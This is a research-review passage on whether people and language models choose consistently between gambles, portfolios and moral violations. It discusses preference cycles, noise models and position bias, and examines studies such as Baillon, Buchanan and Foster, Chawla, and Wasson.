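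The last step was to build the gambles. With the average amounts, one of the 14 sets looks like this:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €76 | €76 | €46 |
| B | €46 | €90 | €61 |
| C | €61 | €61 | €76 |

The three states are equally likely. A is two steps ahead of B in the first state and one step behind in each of the other two, so a regret-averse student should choose A over B. For the same reason, the student should choose B over C and C over A.

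The students rarely chose in cycles. Of their 700 patterns of answers, 28 formed the predicted cycle and 45 the reverse, about 10% in total. Random errors alone could explain this. When Baillon and colleagues repeated some of the questions, the students gave the same answer 73% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 16%. At that rate, people with consistent rankings would show cycles about 13% of the time. Simulated students who were regret-averse and also made errors showed cycles about 50% of the time under realistic assumptions.

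The students' choices showed some sign of regret. Among the students whose regret functions were clearly curved, those with stronger regret aversion showed the predicted cycle more often, but none had more than three cycles in 14 sets. Prospect theory, which assumes that people misjudge probabilities but still rank gambles consistently, predicted the choices better.

Baillon and colleagues acknowledge that they measured regret with two-outcome gambles but tested it with three-outcome gambles, which may have led students to simplify. Even so, this is the most direct test of regret theory's prediction, and the theory did badly. The lopsided cycles in the earlier experiments may have some other cause. For instance, those gambles often included a prize of zero, which Baillon and colleagues deliberately avoided.

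The psychologist Michael Birnbaum and his co-authors have also found few cycles. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008) found some evidence of cycles in only a small number of people. A 2010 study by Birnbaum contradicted models in which people consider prizes and probabilities one at a time, as in Tversky's explanation.

### Evidence that some cycles are real

Butler and Pogrebna found more cycles with gambles based on the paradox of probable winners, in which each gamble is likely to pay more than the next, and the last is likely to pay more than the first. For some sets of gambles, a cycle was the most common pattern, even after they used weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality to allow for noise.

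Birnbaum objected that these conditions cannot separate cycles from a combination of changing preferences and errors. He reanalysed the data in 2020 with a true-and-error model, which uses repeated answers to estimate the error rate. He still found significant violations of transitivity, but argued that they did not fit Butler and Pogrebna's explanation. In a later analysis, he found that most participants were consistent but that 7 of 22 had cyclic preferences at least some of the time. This result is stronger evidence than a count of cycles, because it comes from a critic of the original analysis and allows for errors.

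Alós-Ferrer and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence, using response times. Suppose someone chooses between x and y many times, and we start a clock at the beginning of each choice. For every time t, we count how many choices of x and how many choices of y took no longer than t. If x is never behind, the method concludes that the person likes x at least as much as y. In symbols, the condition is

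P(xy) F_xy(t) ≥ P(yx) F_yx(t) for every t,

where P(xy) is the proportion of choices that went to x, and F_xy(t) is the share of those choices that took no longer than t.

This works if a person chooses x when V + ε is positive, where V is their strength of preference and ε is noise that averages zero, and chooses faster the further V + ε is from zero. The choices of x made by time t are then the ones where V + ε is above some threshold s, and the choices of y are the ones where it is below −s. The average of V + ε equals

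∫ [P(V + ε > s) − P(V + ε < −s)] ds,

taken over all s from zero upwards. If x is never behind, the expression in brackets is never negative, so the average cannot be negative either. Since the noise averages zero, V must be at least zero.

The method can therefore handle the skewed noise that makes weak stochastic transitivity unreliable. For example, the agent that prefers A to C chooses C 60% of the time because of skewed noise. V + ε is −1 when it chooses C and +4 when it chooses A, so it chooses A faster. Among the fastest choices A is more common, but across all choices C is more common, so the method draws no conclusion.

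Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments, by Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro (2015) and by Kalenscher and colleagues (2010). Both used gambles much like Tversky's. The researchers looked at loops of options, meaning any closed chain of comparisons, whichever way the person chose. Averaged over people, the results were:

| | Davis-Stober and colleagues | Kalenscher and colleagues |
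|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 30 |
| Answers per pair | 12 in each of four conditions | 20 |
| Pairs with a revealed preference | 57% | 77% |
| Loops with every preference revealed | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those loops that were nontransitive | 19% | 14% |

The 19% and 14% in the last row are shares of the loops in which the method could determine every preference, not shares of people who have cyclic preferences. Each person's share ranged from 2% to 40% in the first experiment and from 0% to 50% in the second.

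A simpler calculation in Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' 2024 version also suggests that many cycles don't come from noise. They called a choice slow if it took longer than the person's median response time. If cycles came from noise, most should contain a slow choice, but 54% of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity in the first experiment and 90% in the second contained none.

Some of the cycles could still be due to chance. The proof assumes that we know the true choice probabilities and response times, but in the experiments these were estimated from only 12 or 20 answers per pair. If someone were indifferent between two gambles and equally quick to choose either, then on raw counts one gamble would never fall behind in about 45% of runs of 12 answers and 35% of runs of 20. The method would then report a preference that does not exist, and a few of these false preferences could form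 a cycle. The percentages in the table are therefore best read as estimates.

The most common cycles also don't support a single explanation. In the second experiment, one of them matched Tversky's rule. People repeatedly accepted a slightly lower chance of winning for a larger prize, but refused when the same changes came all at once. The most common cycle in the first experiment went the other way, so ignoring small differences in probability can't explain it. People twice accepted a smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then chose the larger prize when the two steps were combined.

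Other analyses of Kalenscher and colleagues' data give different estimates of how many people have cyclic preferences. One found that models allowing such preferences best described 7 of the 30 participants, while another found that such a model fitted 14 of them well. The evidence that some cycles are real is stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of how common they are.

### What carries over to machines

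Most of the experimental designs work for a language model, and some work better than they do for people. A tester can ask one model to choose between the same two gambles hundreds of times, so they need not pool answers from different models. They can also measure a model's regret function and design gambles to fit it, as Baillon and colleagues did for students. The controls matter as much as they do for people. The tester should vary which gamble comes first, keep the number of columns for each prize constant, and include some questions with an obviously better answer to check that the model's choices depend on the amounts.

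The equivalent of Tversky's screening would be to try 18 prompts on a model and report only the eight that produced cycles, which would exaggerate how common cycles are. Regenwetter and colleagues also recommend letting people say that they are indifferent, because a forced choice between equally good gambles can create a cycle by chance. The same option would help with a model, provided the tester checks that the model doesn't use it to avoid difficult questions.

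The human results suggest that real cycles are uncommon and depend on the gambles, so a few arbitrary triples are unlikely to reveal them. A better test uses gambles for which a specific rule, such as ignoring small differences in probability, predicts a cycle. The human percentages may not hold for language models, which may use different rules and make different kinds of errors.

Response times are the main measure that does not carry over from people to models, since a model's speed depends on its hardware. Fatigue and memory of earlier answers are not concerns when each question starts a new conversation. With people, experimenters had to add distracting questions to counter such memory. But a model's training data may include the experiments. Tversky's gambles are famous enough that a model could recognise them and give the answer it associates with a rational person, so a tester should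 change the amounts, the probabilities and the story.

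## Are language models consistent when they choose between gambles and portfolios?

The language models tested so far seldom choose in cycles between gambles or investments. Some of these results are weaker evidence of consistent preferences than they seem, because a model with no preferences can do well on those tests. Irrelevant details, such as which option comes first, also affect the models' choices, mostly when two options are close in value.

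### Llama models and Tversky's gambles

Song and colleagues tested ten of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on five sets of five gambles, which included Tversky's and similar ones. Half were base models, which continue a text, and half were chat or instruct models, which Meta had trained further to respond to users. Each prompt described two gambles and ended with "I choose Gamble", so the model only had to add a number. The chance of winning appeared as a fraction or a percentage, and the prize as a bare number, with a dollar sign or with the word "dollars". They tested each model on every pair within each set, in both orders, in all six formats and with ten random seeds, which produced 60,000 answers.

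The researchers computed two Bayes factors for each model, gamble set and format, one for weak stochastic transitivity and one for a mixture of rankings. Only 11 of these 600 factors gave substantial evidence against transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 came from the format that combined percentages with dollar signs.

Ten of the 11 were violations of the mixture condition. A model with a single ranking can also fail this condition if some pairs are harder to compare than others. The only violation of weak stochastic transitivity came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, so the majority choices clearly seemed to form a cycle in one of the 300 combinations of model, gambles and format.

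The base models had no violations, but they may have had no preferences either. Song and colleagues pooled the answers from both orders of each pair, so a model that always chose whichever gamble was labelled Gamble 1 would appear to choose each gamble exactly 10 times out of 20. Such answers fit a mixture of rankings very well. Only about 5% of all possible choice probabilities for five gambles satisfy the mixture condition, which limits the Bayes factor for the mixture to about 20, and this model would score about 19. Its Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity would be exactly 1, which is inconclusive. The base models' answers consistently favoured the mixture over weak stochastic transitivity, as the answers of a model that ignored the gambles would.

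The chat and instruct models may have failed more often because they had stronger preferences, which gave them more chances to contradict themselves. Song and colleagues suspect that the extra training made answers more variable, but they could not establish the cause.

The researchers allowed only one-token answers (a word or part of a word) because some base models rambled. One wrote that it chose Gamble 1, then Gamble 2, then neither. The restriction also prevented the ten models, all now old, from reasoning before they answered.

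### What reasoning changes

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compares models that reason before answering with models that do not. It tests both kinds on four axioms. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, an expected-utility function can represent them. A model's score on an axiom is roughly the share of tests it passes.

| Axiom | Example of a test | What counts as a pass |
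|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $100 today or $105 tomorrow, asked in both orders | The same choice both times |
| Transitivity | Three options, compared two at a time | No cycle |
| Continuity | $20 for certain, or a p% chance of $30 and otherwise $10, with p rising from 0 to 100 in steps of 5 | A single switch from the sure amount to the gamble |
| Independence | $30 or $20, then a 67% chance of one or the other, with $10 otherwise | The same preference in both questions |

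Reasoning models scored higher than non-reasoning models across model families and sizes. The Qwen3 models provide the cleanest comparison because the same weights can run with reasoning on or off.

A likely explanation is that reasoning models choose by expected value, which rules out cycles. When Qwen3-4B could reason, it nearly always chose whichever was worth more on average, the gamble or the sure amount. Models without reasoning often barely responded to the difference in average value.

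The scores are imperfect evidence of consistent preferences. Tak and colleagues told the model to maximise its monetary gain in the continuity and independence questions, so it could pass by doing arithmetic, whatever its own preferences. The completeness score partly measures sensitivity to order, which is a different fault from being unable to compare two options. A model that picked at random in every comparison would still pass 75% of the transitivity tests. The researchers also always took the model's most likely output, so the answers don't show whether a preference was firm or nearly a tie.

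A model's answer may not match the reasoning that precedes it. When Qwen3-8B had to choose between $20 and $30, it reasoned that an AI cannot receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

Consistency in choosing between gambles did not extend to prices either. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B would sell items such as a mug or a notebook for $5.17 on average but would pay $7.89 to buy them. A trader could profit by buying items from the model and selling them back. People usually do the opposite, asking more for something they own than they would pay for it.

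Tak and colleagues also induced emotions, either by telling a model to act as if it felt them or by altering its internal activity. Both methods slightly lowered the scores, and stronger emotions lowered them more. When told to act afraid, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled, even on very favourable terms, so its choices in that role contradict its usual ones.

### Reading choice probabilities from the model

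With an open-weight model, a tester can avoid asking the same question hundreds of times. Before it produces a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. If u(A) is the logit of the answer "A" and τ is the temperature, the model chooses "A" with probability

P(A) = exp(u(A)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This rule is called softmax. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out that it is identical to the logit model that economists use for human choices, which is a single-score noise model.

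The noise must follow a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Suppose each logit u(j) receives independent noise τε(j). For a given ε(A), the probability that "A" beats every other token is the product of the probabilities that it beats each one. Averaging this product over all values of ε(A) gives

∫ e^(−ε) exp(−K e^(−ε)) dε = 1/K, where K = Σ exp((u(j) − u(A))/τ),

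and 1/K is the softmax formula.

The odds of "A" against "B" are therefore exp((u(A) − u(B))/τ). If the logits differ by 1, the model chooses "A" over "B" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88% of the time at a temperature of ½. These probabilities can be calculated from one run of the model. Companies don't usually reveal the logits of closed models, so Buchanan and Foster mostly estimated those models' probabilities from 20 to 50 answers per question.

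The identity does not show that a model has consistent preferences, because the model computes new logits for every prompt. A's logit could be one higher than B's in one prompt, B's one higher than C's in another, and C's one higher than A's in a third. Every choice would follow the formula exactly, but the model would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A 73% of the time each.

The shortcut also works only when the model answers immediately. If the model reasons first, the final logits depend on the reasoning it happened to write, so the tester has to go back to sampling.

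### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, all without a built-in reasoning step. They described each portfolio by its expected return (2% to 18%) and its standard deviation (10% to 55%), which measures how widely returns vary. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so that any fixed advantage for the first option would cancel out. They then computed six indices, each between 0 and 1:

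- Completeness: the probability that the model answers with one of the labels on offer.
- Reflexivity: when A and B are the same portfolio, 1 if the model chooses each label equally often and 0 if it always chooses one of them.
- Monotonicity: how often the model favours a portfolio that has both a higher return and a lower risk.
- Transitivity: among triples where the model favours A over B and B over C, how often it also favours A over C.
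- Continuity: how often the model passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually changes from worse than another to better.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how little the odds between two portfolios change when a third appears that is worse than both. If the odds change by a factor of r, the score is 2/(1 + r), so tripling them gives 0.5.

Every model scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. Completeness was at least 0.9 for all but Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 0.758. The other three indices varied more:

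| Model | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
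| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

A model that chose at random would score about 0.5 on this transitivity index, so most of these scores are very high. The exception is Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had a cycle in about one in seven of the triples that counted. Buchanan and Foster give 0.957 as the lowest score in their text, but Haiku's is lower. They estimated Haiku's preferences from 25 answers per question, so chance may have created some of its cycles.

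The test was also fairly easy. In a third of the comparisons given to the open-weight models, one portfolio was better on both return and risk, and all the models chose it every time. A triple made up entirely of such comparisons therefore cannot produce a cycle.

### Stable rankings, unstable strength

A model can be almost perfectly transitive and still fail the tests of reflexivity and independence. Those tests depend on how strongly the model favours one answer, whereas the transitivity index depends only on which portfolio it favours after averaging over the two presentation orders.

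Suppose a model's logits favour portfolio A over B by 3 points, and whichever portfolio comes first gets an extra point. A leads by 4 points when it comes first and by 2 when it comes second, so the model chooses A either way. If A's lead without the order effect is only half a point, A leads by 1.5 points when it comes first but trails by 0.5 when it comes second. A tester who averages the two orders still finds a stable half-point preference for A, but a user who asks only once gets A or B depending on the order.

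If A, B and C are within a point of each other, the same bonus can turn a consistent ranking into a cycle, as with the assistant that always takes the first laptop listed.

Buchanan and Foster's results follow this pattern. They counted how often the seven open-weight models chose the same position in both orders of the portfolios, which means that position rather than content determined the choice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened 14% of the time when the model had to trade return against risk, and 42% of the time when the portfolios were about equally good according to the model's own estimated preferences.

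The 14% came from choices between different portfolios, where the user needs the model's judgement and position bias lets whoever writes the list influence what the model buys. The paper regards position bias as harmless when two portfolios are identical, since the user gets the same thing either way.

An irrelevant third option also has the most effect when the model is nearly indifferent between the first two. Suppose adding the option divides the odds of choosing A over B by three. If the model previously chose A 95% of the time, it will now choose A in 86% of the cases where it picks A or B. If it previously chose A 60% of the time, it will now choose A in only 33% of those cases, so its preference switches to B.

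Buchanan and Foster's table offers only weak support for their suggestion that the same sensitivity to position causes both failures. They reason that models with low reflexivity also tend to have low independence scores, but the correlation across the twelve models is about 0.24, and Gemini has one of the highest independence scores despite having the lowest possible reflexivity.

Weak preferences also raise both indices. A model that tossed a coin for every choice would score 1 on each. Llama 3.1 8B has the best scores in the table, but its logits respond least to differences between portfolios, about 40 times less than those of Gemma 4, which has the lowest independence score. Buchanan and Foster also trained three otherwise identical versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same risk preference at strengths of 1, 2 and 4, and their independence scores fell from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.50. A low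 score may therefore mean only that a model has strong preferences, so a tester should check whether the favoured option changes.

### Changing the wording

The ranking itself can change with the wording of the question. Buchanan and Foster summarise each model's attitude to risk by fitting the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and a larger β means more aversion to risk. In the main experiment, β was positive for every model and ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. They also tried two other wordings on the open-weight models. For Llama 3.1 8B, β fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015 when a compact list replaced full sentences.

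That difference is large enough to reverse some choices. For example, suppose one portfolio has a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 40%, and a safer one has 6% and 20%. With the original wording, the fitted utilities are −3.9 for the riskier portfolio and 2.0 for the safer one. With the compact list, they are 11.7 and 5.9. But this model's preferences are so weak that its fitted probability of choosing the riskier portfolio rises only from about 44% to about 53%.

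Attitudes to risk changed less in most of the other models. Transitivity within a single wording also varied, and was as low as 0.89 for Gemma 2 and Ministral 3.

Position bias grew in all four small models that Buchanan and Foster asked to explain their reasoning, though in Qwen 3 8B it switched from favouring the first option to favouring the second. For Llama 3.1 8B, the odds of choosing the first of two otherwise equal portfolios rose from about 1.2 to 1 to about 14 to 1. Explaining also strengthened the models' preferences, but the bias grew by more.

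This seems to conflict with the higher scores that Tak and colleagues found for reasoning models, which were based partly on a test with the order reversed. This may be because most of those models were trained to reason, whereas Buchanan and Foster only told models to explain themselves before choosing. Asking a model to think first therefore won't necessarily make it more consistent.

Training aimed at the problem worked better. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a utility function with β = 0.0045, and their method then estimated its β at 0.0046 on new portfolios. This shows that the method can recover a known preference. When they also trained the model to ignore position and irrelevant options, its independence score rose to 0.80, from 0.59 in an earlier version, but its transitivity score fell from 0.999 to 0.958, with cycles in 5 of 120 triples.

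### Regret aversion

None of these three studies set out to measure regret aversion, and the designs of two of them make it hard to detect. Song and colleagues did not specify which prizes would occur together, and Buchanan and Foster described portfolios without listing their possible outcomes, so neither design allows the re-pairing test.

Tak and colleagues' choices between a gamble and a sure amount do provide some indirect evidence. Suppose an agent uses the signed square and can take a sure amount S or a chance p of winning G. It will take the gamble when

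p(G − S)² > (1 − p)S².

When the chance of winning is 30%, the agent accepts any prize above 2.53 times the sure amount, although a gamble at that threshold is worth only 76% of the sure amount on average. When the chance is 70%, it accepts only gambles worth at least 116% of the sure amount. Tak and colleagues used eight probabilities from 30% to 70%, and gambles worth between 15% less and 15% more than the sure amount. This agent would accept a quarter of the gambles worth 15% less and refuse one in eight of those worth 15% more.

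Qwen3-4B behaved differently when it could reason, switching sharply between the gamble and the sure amount at the point where their average values were equal. This is evidence against strong regret aversion in this small model, at least for gains of this size, though the test could have missed a much weaker form.

Newer models may behave differently, since all twelve models in the portfolio study were available by June 2026 and several were already old by then. Buchanan and Foster also required an immediate one-token answer, so their results are a poor guide to agents that reason at length before buying.

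## Are language models consistent when they rank values and judgments?

Large models rarely choose in cycles when they rank values and judgments, either. But often no single set of scores fits the strength of their preferences, and researchers disagree about why. Values are a harder test than gambles because a model can compare two gambles by calculating their average payoffs, but it has no such formula for deciding whether cruelty to an animal is worse than cheating in an exam.

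### A utility function for 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that language models have coherent preferences, and that larger models' preferences are more coherent. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed each of 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". For each pair, they collected ten answers with the outcomes in each order and pooled all 20. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they tested only about 9,000 that were likely to be the most informative.

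They then gave each outcome a normally distributed score, with its own mean μ and its own spread σ. The chance of choosing x over y is

P(xy) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the means are 1 apart and both spreads are 0.5, the model picks the better outcome 92% of the time.

The researchers tested the scores by using them to predict the majority choice in pairs they had left out of the fit. For GPT-4o, the predictions were right 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Accuracy rose with a model's results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (r = 0.76). In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly drawn triples formed a cycle.

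Position bias cannot explain GPT-4o's result. A model that chooses purely by position splits 10 to 10 on every pair, but GPT-4o gave its more frequent answer 90.3% of the time on average. With an average that high, at most about a fifth of the pairs could have split 10 to 10.

The test is fairly easy, though. Most pairs drawn from such a varied list are far apart in value, like a ceramic mug and $5,000, while cycles tend to arise among options that are close in value or each better in different ways. Predicting which outcome wins a majority is also easier than predicting the size of the majority. And 92% accuracy doesn't show whether the errors are random.

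### Does one score per option fit?

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models to see whether such misses are random. The models compared every pair within four lists of 50 items. Depending on the list, they chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two US cities or the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers used four wordings, two of which gave the model a role such as professional comedian. They also showed each pair in both orders and labelled the items with random letters.

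The researchers measured how far, on average, the answers fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, beyond what a single-score noise model would produce by chance. They rejected the single-score model in nearly all cases. The excess remained when they kept the wording and the order fixed. In the table, the first number is the excess under those fixed conditions, in percentage points, and the second is the number of rankings they inferred from the pooled answers.

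| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | Half-lives | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 / 4.9 | 2.4 / 1.6* | 2.1 / 4.1 | 1.7 / 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.6 / 3.9 | 1.2 / 2.0 | 1.9 / 2.0 | 1.7 / 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 / 1.9 | 2.8 / 1.0 | 4.1 / 1.0 | 2.4 / 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 / 1.0 | 1.1 / 3.1 | 3.1 / 1.0 | 1.1 / 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 / 2.4 | 5.8 / 3.5* | 7.7 / 1.0 | 6.3 / 4.9 |
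| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 / 2.8* | 3.8 / 1.9 | 5.5 / 4.5 | 3.0 / 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6 / 2.9 | 1.7 / 1.0 | not given / 3.0* | 0.02 / 1.1 |

(An asterisk marks an estimate on which the fitting procedure had not properly settled.)

Two of the four tasks have right answers, and the models are inconsistent on those too. Qwen 2.5 was less consistent about half-lives than about whom to sacrifice. DeepSeek-R1's answers about cities fitted several rankings. Two of these put Denver third in the country and the most common one put it 41st, when it is actually 19th. The measure therefore reflects patchy knowledge as well as conflicting values, so a tester who finds inconsistent moral choices should compare the result with a factual task of similar difficulty.

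The rejection also doesn't apply to the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because Chawla and colleagues' test assumes that every option has the same noise, whereas the 2025 study gave each outcome its own spread. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, with spreads of 0.3 for A and B and 3 for C. The model then gives a probability of 0.99 for choosing A over B, 0.63 for B over C and 0.75 for A over C. The strong condition fails because 0.75 is less than 0.99, even though A has the highest mean and C the lowest. An agent could therefore fail the test merely because it is unsure how good C is.

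### The case for several rankings

Chawla and colleagues favour another explanation, the "parliament of thoughts". A language model learns from millions of authors with incompatible values, so its answers may come from several rankings, each consistent. They fitted up to five sets of Bradley-Terry scores to each model's answers. For every answer, the fitted model picks one of the sets at random, then either tosses a coin or chooses according to the scores. The number of rankings in the table is adjusted for how often each is used, so two rankings with equal shares count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4.

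To check that the extra rankings weren't just fitting noise, the researchers predicted choices for pairs they had left out. In most cases, the mixture did at least as well as a single set of scores, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

They also fitted the mixture to human answers to the dilemmas. The most common ranking, with a 59% share, protected children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. Several rankings are easy to explain in the human data because the answers came from many people. Gemma 4's answers fitted a single ranking, which resembled the most common human one. The rankings inferred for Gemma 3 were harder to interpret. One spared pregnant women but sacrificed small children.

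The table gives reasons to doubt that mixtures explain most of the inconsistency. The method found about one ranking in nine of the 28 cells, but the excess shortfall is still more than a percentage point in eight of those nine. OLMo's 7.7 points on half-lives is among the largest in the table. A single set of Bradley-Terry scores cannot produce these excess shortfalls, so they must have some other cause, such as pairs that are unusually hard to compare. If mixtures were the main cause, models with more rankings should also have larger shortfalls, but the correlation is only about 0.3.

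High counts are also hard to interpret. Two of them reach 4.9, close to the maximum of five, and in simulations the method became less reliable when there really were five rankings. The researchers also pooled all the wordings and both orders before fitting the mixture, so some of the "rankings" may be effects of the prompt. For example, a model might judge jokes differently when asked to play a comedian.

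### Moral choices, one set at a time

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) avoided pooling in their main analysis. They took seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people moralise about: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each one-sentence vignette describes a violation of one principle. In one block of seven, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats (physical care), a professor gives a student a bad grade because he dislikes him (fairness), and an American ambassador jokes in Britain about how stupid Americans are (loyalty).

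Each model had to choose which of two violations was morally worse. The researchers presented six blocks of violations, from severe to mild, in two orders each, which makes 12 sets of 21 choices per model. With reasoning switched off, they recorded the probabilities that the model gave to "1" and "2" as its first token instead of sampling answers, so the probabilities contain no sampling error.

The paper tests each set against weak stochastic transitivity, against a strict version in which every choice must follow one ranking at least 90% of the time, and against a mixture of rankings. The last column shows the number of cyclic triples in the paper's list of violations.

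| Model | Sets passing weak test | Strict test | Mixture test | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 | 2 of 420 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 | 39 of 2,100 |

Only 1.9% of the triples of vignettes were cyclic (0.5% for GPT-5.2), compared with the 25% expected if each majority had been a coin toss. But each set of seven vignettes contains 35 triples, and one cycle fails the whole set, so only 36 of 60 sets passed even the weak test. With coin tosses, about one set in 400 would have passed. These models look much less consistent than the large ones in the 2025 study mostly because the researchers counted different things.

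In the second block, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each had exactly one cycle, and it involved the same three vignettes in both models and in both orders. In one, a staff member interrupts the mayor's speech. In another, a boy tells a woman she looks like her overweight bulldog. In the third, a retired general announces that he would never buy an American product. Neither sampling error nor a simple preference for one position explains a cycle that persists when the order is reversed. The next step would be to reword the question and see whether the cycle remains.

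### What happened when the order changed

Reversing the order in which the vignettes appeared changed the ranking or the list of violations in 26 of 30 cases. In eight of the 30, it changed whether the set passed the weak test.

The figure of 26 combines very small changes with very large ones. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek gave rankings in both orders for nine blocks in total, and reversing the order changed at most three of the 21 pairwise verdicts in each block. Gemini, Grok and Llama 4 gave rankings in both orders for five blocks in total, and reversing the order changed 17 to 20 verdicts in each, so the second ranking was nearly the reverse of the first.

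A strong position bias could produce an inverted ranking. If every set showed the principles in a fixed sequence, a model that always chose "1" would appear to rank them in that sequence, with perfect transitivity, and reversing each pair would invert the ranking. An error in matching the reversed answers to their vignettes would have the same effect. Wasson and colleagues have published the probabilities, so others can check. In either case, the numbers of sets that passed each test would not change, because reversing every choice in a set doesn't change how transitive it is.

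### Averages that look more consistent than their parts

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets, as many studies of moral judgment do. Four of the five models now passed both the weak test and the mixture test. Gemini's averaged set passed the mixture test, although none of its 12 individual sets had. The four models that passed both tests all appeared to rank physical care first and loyalty last, much as most people do.

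Averaging can produce this kind of consistency even when the individual sets lack it. If two sets contain opposite cycles, the cycles can cancel out and leave averages that fit a mixture of rankings, as with the agent whose cycle changed direction on some days. Averaging can't make a model fail the mixture test when every set passes it, because an average of mixtures is also a mixture.

With the weak test, however, averaging can also make a model fail. Llama 4 had about one cyclic triple per set before averaging, but 11 of 35 afterwards. Its opposite answers in the two orders probably cancelled out, leaving small, inconsistent differences.

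For three of the four models that passed (Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok), the averaged ranking matched none of the model's own sets. (The paper's text lists GPT-5.2 among the three, but its table shows that GPT-5.2's averaged ranking matches the one it gave in the fourth block.) An exact match is a strict test, because seven principles can be ranked in 5,040 ways. DeepSeek's and Grok's averages each differ from one of their own sets by a single swap of neighbours, and Gemini's differs by two. The averaged rankings summarize some sets fairly well and others badly, especially those that reversal inverted.

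An average over blocks is also hard to interpret because each block contains different vignettes. GPT-5.2 put liberty first in the block where a man stops his wife from leaving home, and physical care first in the block where a woman swerves to run over a squirrel. The options differ between the blocks, so ranking them differently is not inconsistent. A high average for physical care also does not show that a model values that principle most, because human raters judged the physical-care violation worse than the loyalty one in every block (3.2 to 1.9 on a five-point scale in the squirrel block).

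Mazeika and colleagues averaged choices across the two orders but not across different outcomes, so this objection is weaker against their study. Their high average for GPT-4o's majorities shows that its answers in the two orders mostly agreed. If a study reports only the averaged choices, readers can't check whether the answers agreed.

### Several rankings, or none?

The two 2026 studies seem to contradict each other. Chawla and colleagues attribute inconsistent answers to a mixture of rankings, but Wasson and colleagues find that such a mixture fits only 13 of 60 sets.

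A Bradley-Terry model is a mixture of rankings, since every draw of its noise puts the options in some order. Combining several such models, with or without coin tosses, gives another mixture. So if a set of choice probabilities lies outside the limits for a mixture, no combination of Bradley-Terry models can reproduce it exactly. Chawla and colleagues did not check whether the choices they studied fall outside these limits. They showed that several rankings often predict better than one, but this can be true even when neither fits well.

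The mixture test that Wasson and colleagues used can fail a model with firm preferences. Suppose P(AB) and P(BC) are both 1 and P(AC) is 0.99. The ranking is very clear, but the triangle inequality fails because 1 + 1 − 0.99 is more than 1. When researchers estimate probabilities from samples, they allow for such small deviations. Wasson and colleagues had exact probabilities and allowed only for rounding, with a tolerance the paper doesn't state. At least three of the eight sets that passed the strict test failed the mixture test, though the triangle inequality can be off by at most 0.1 in those sets. A measure of how far each set lies from the nearest mixture would be more useful than a pass or fail.

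Pooling answers probably also explains some of the disagreement. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers pooled over wordings and orders, and Wasson and colleagues' data usually fit a mixture once pooled. The two studies might agree if both analyzed each combination of wording and order separately.

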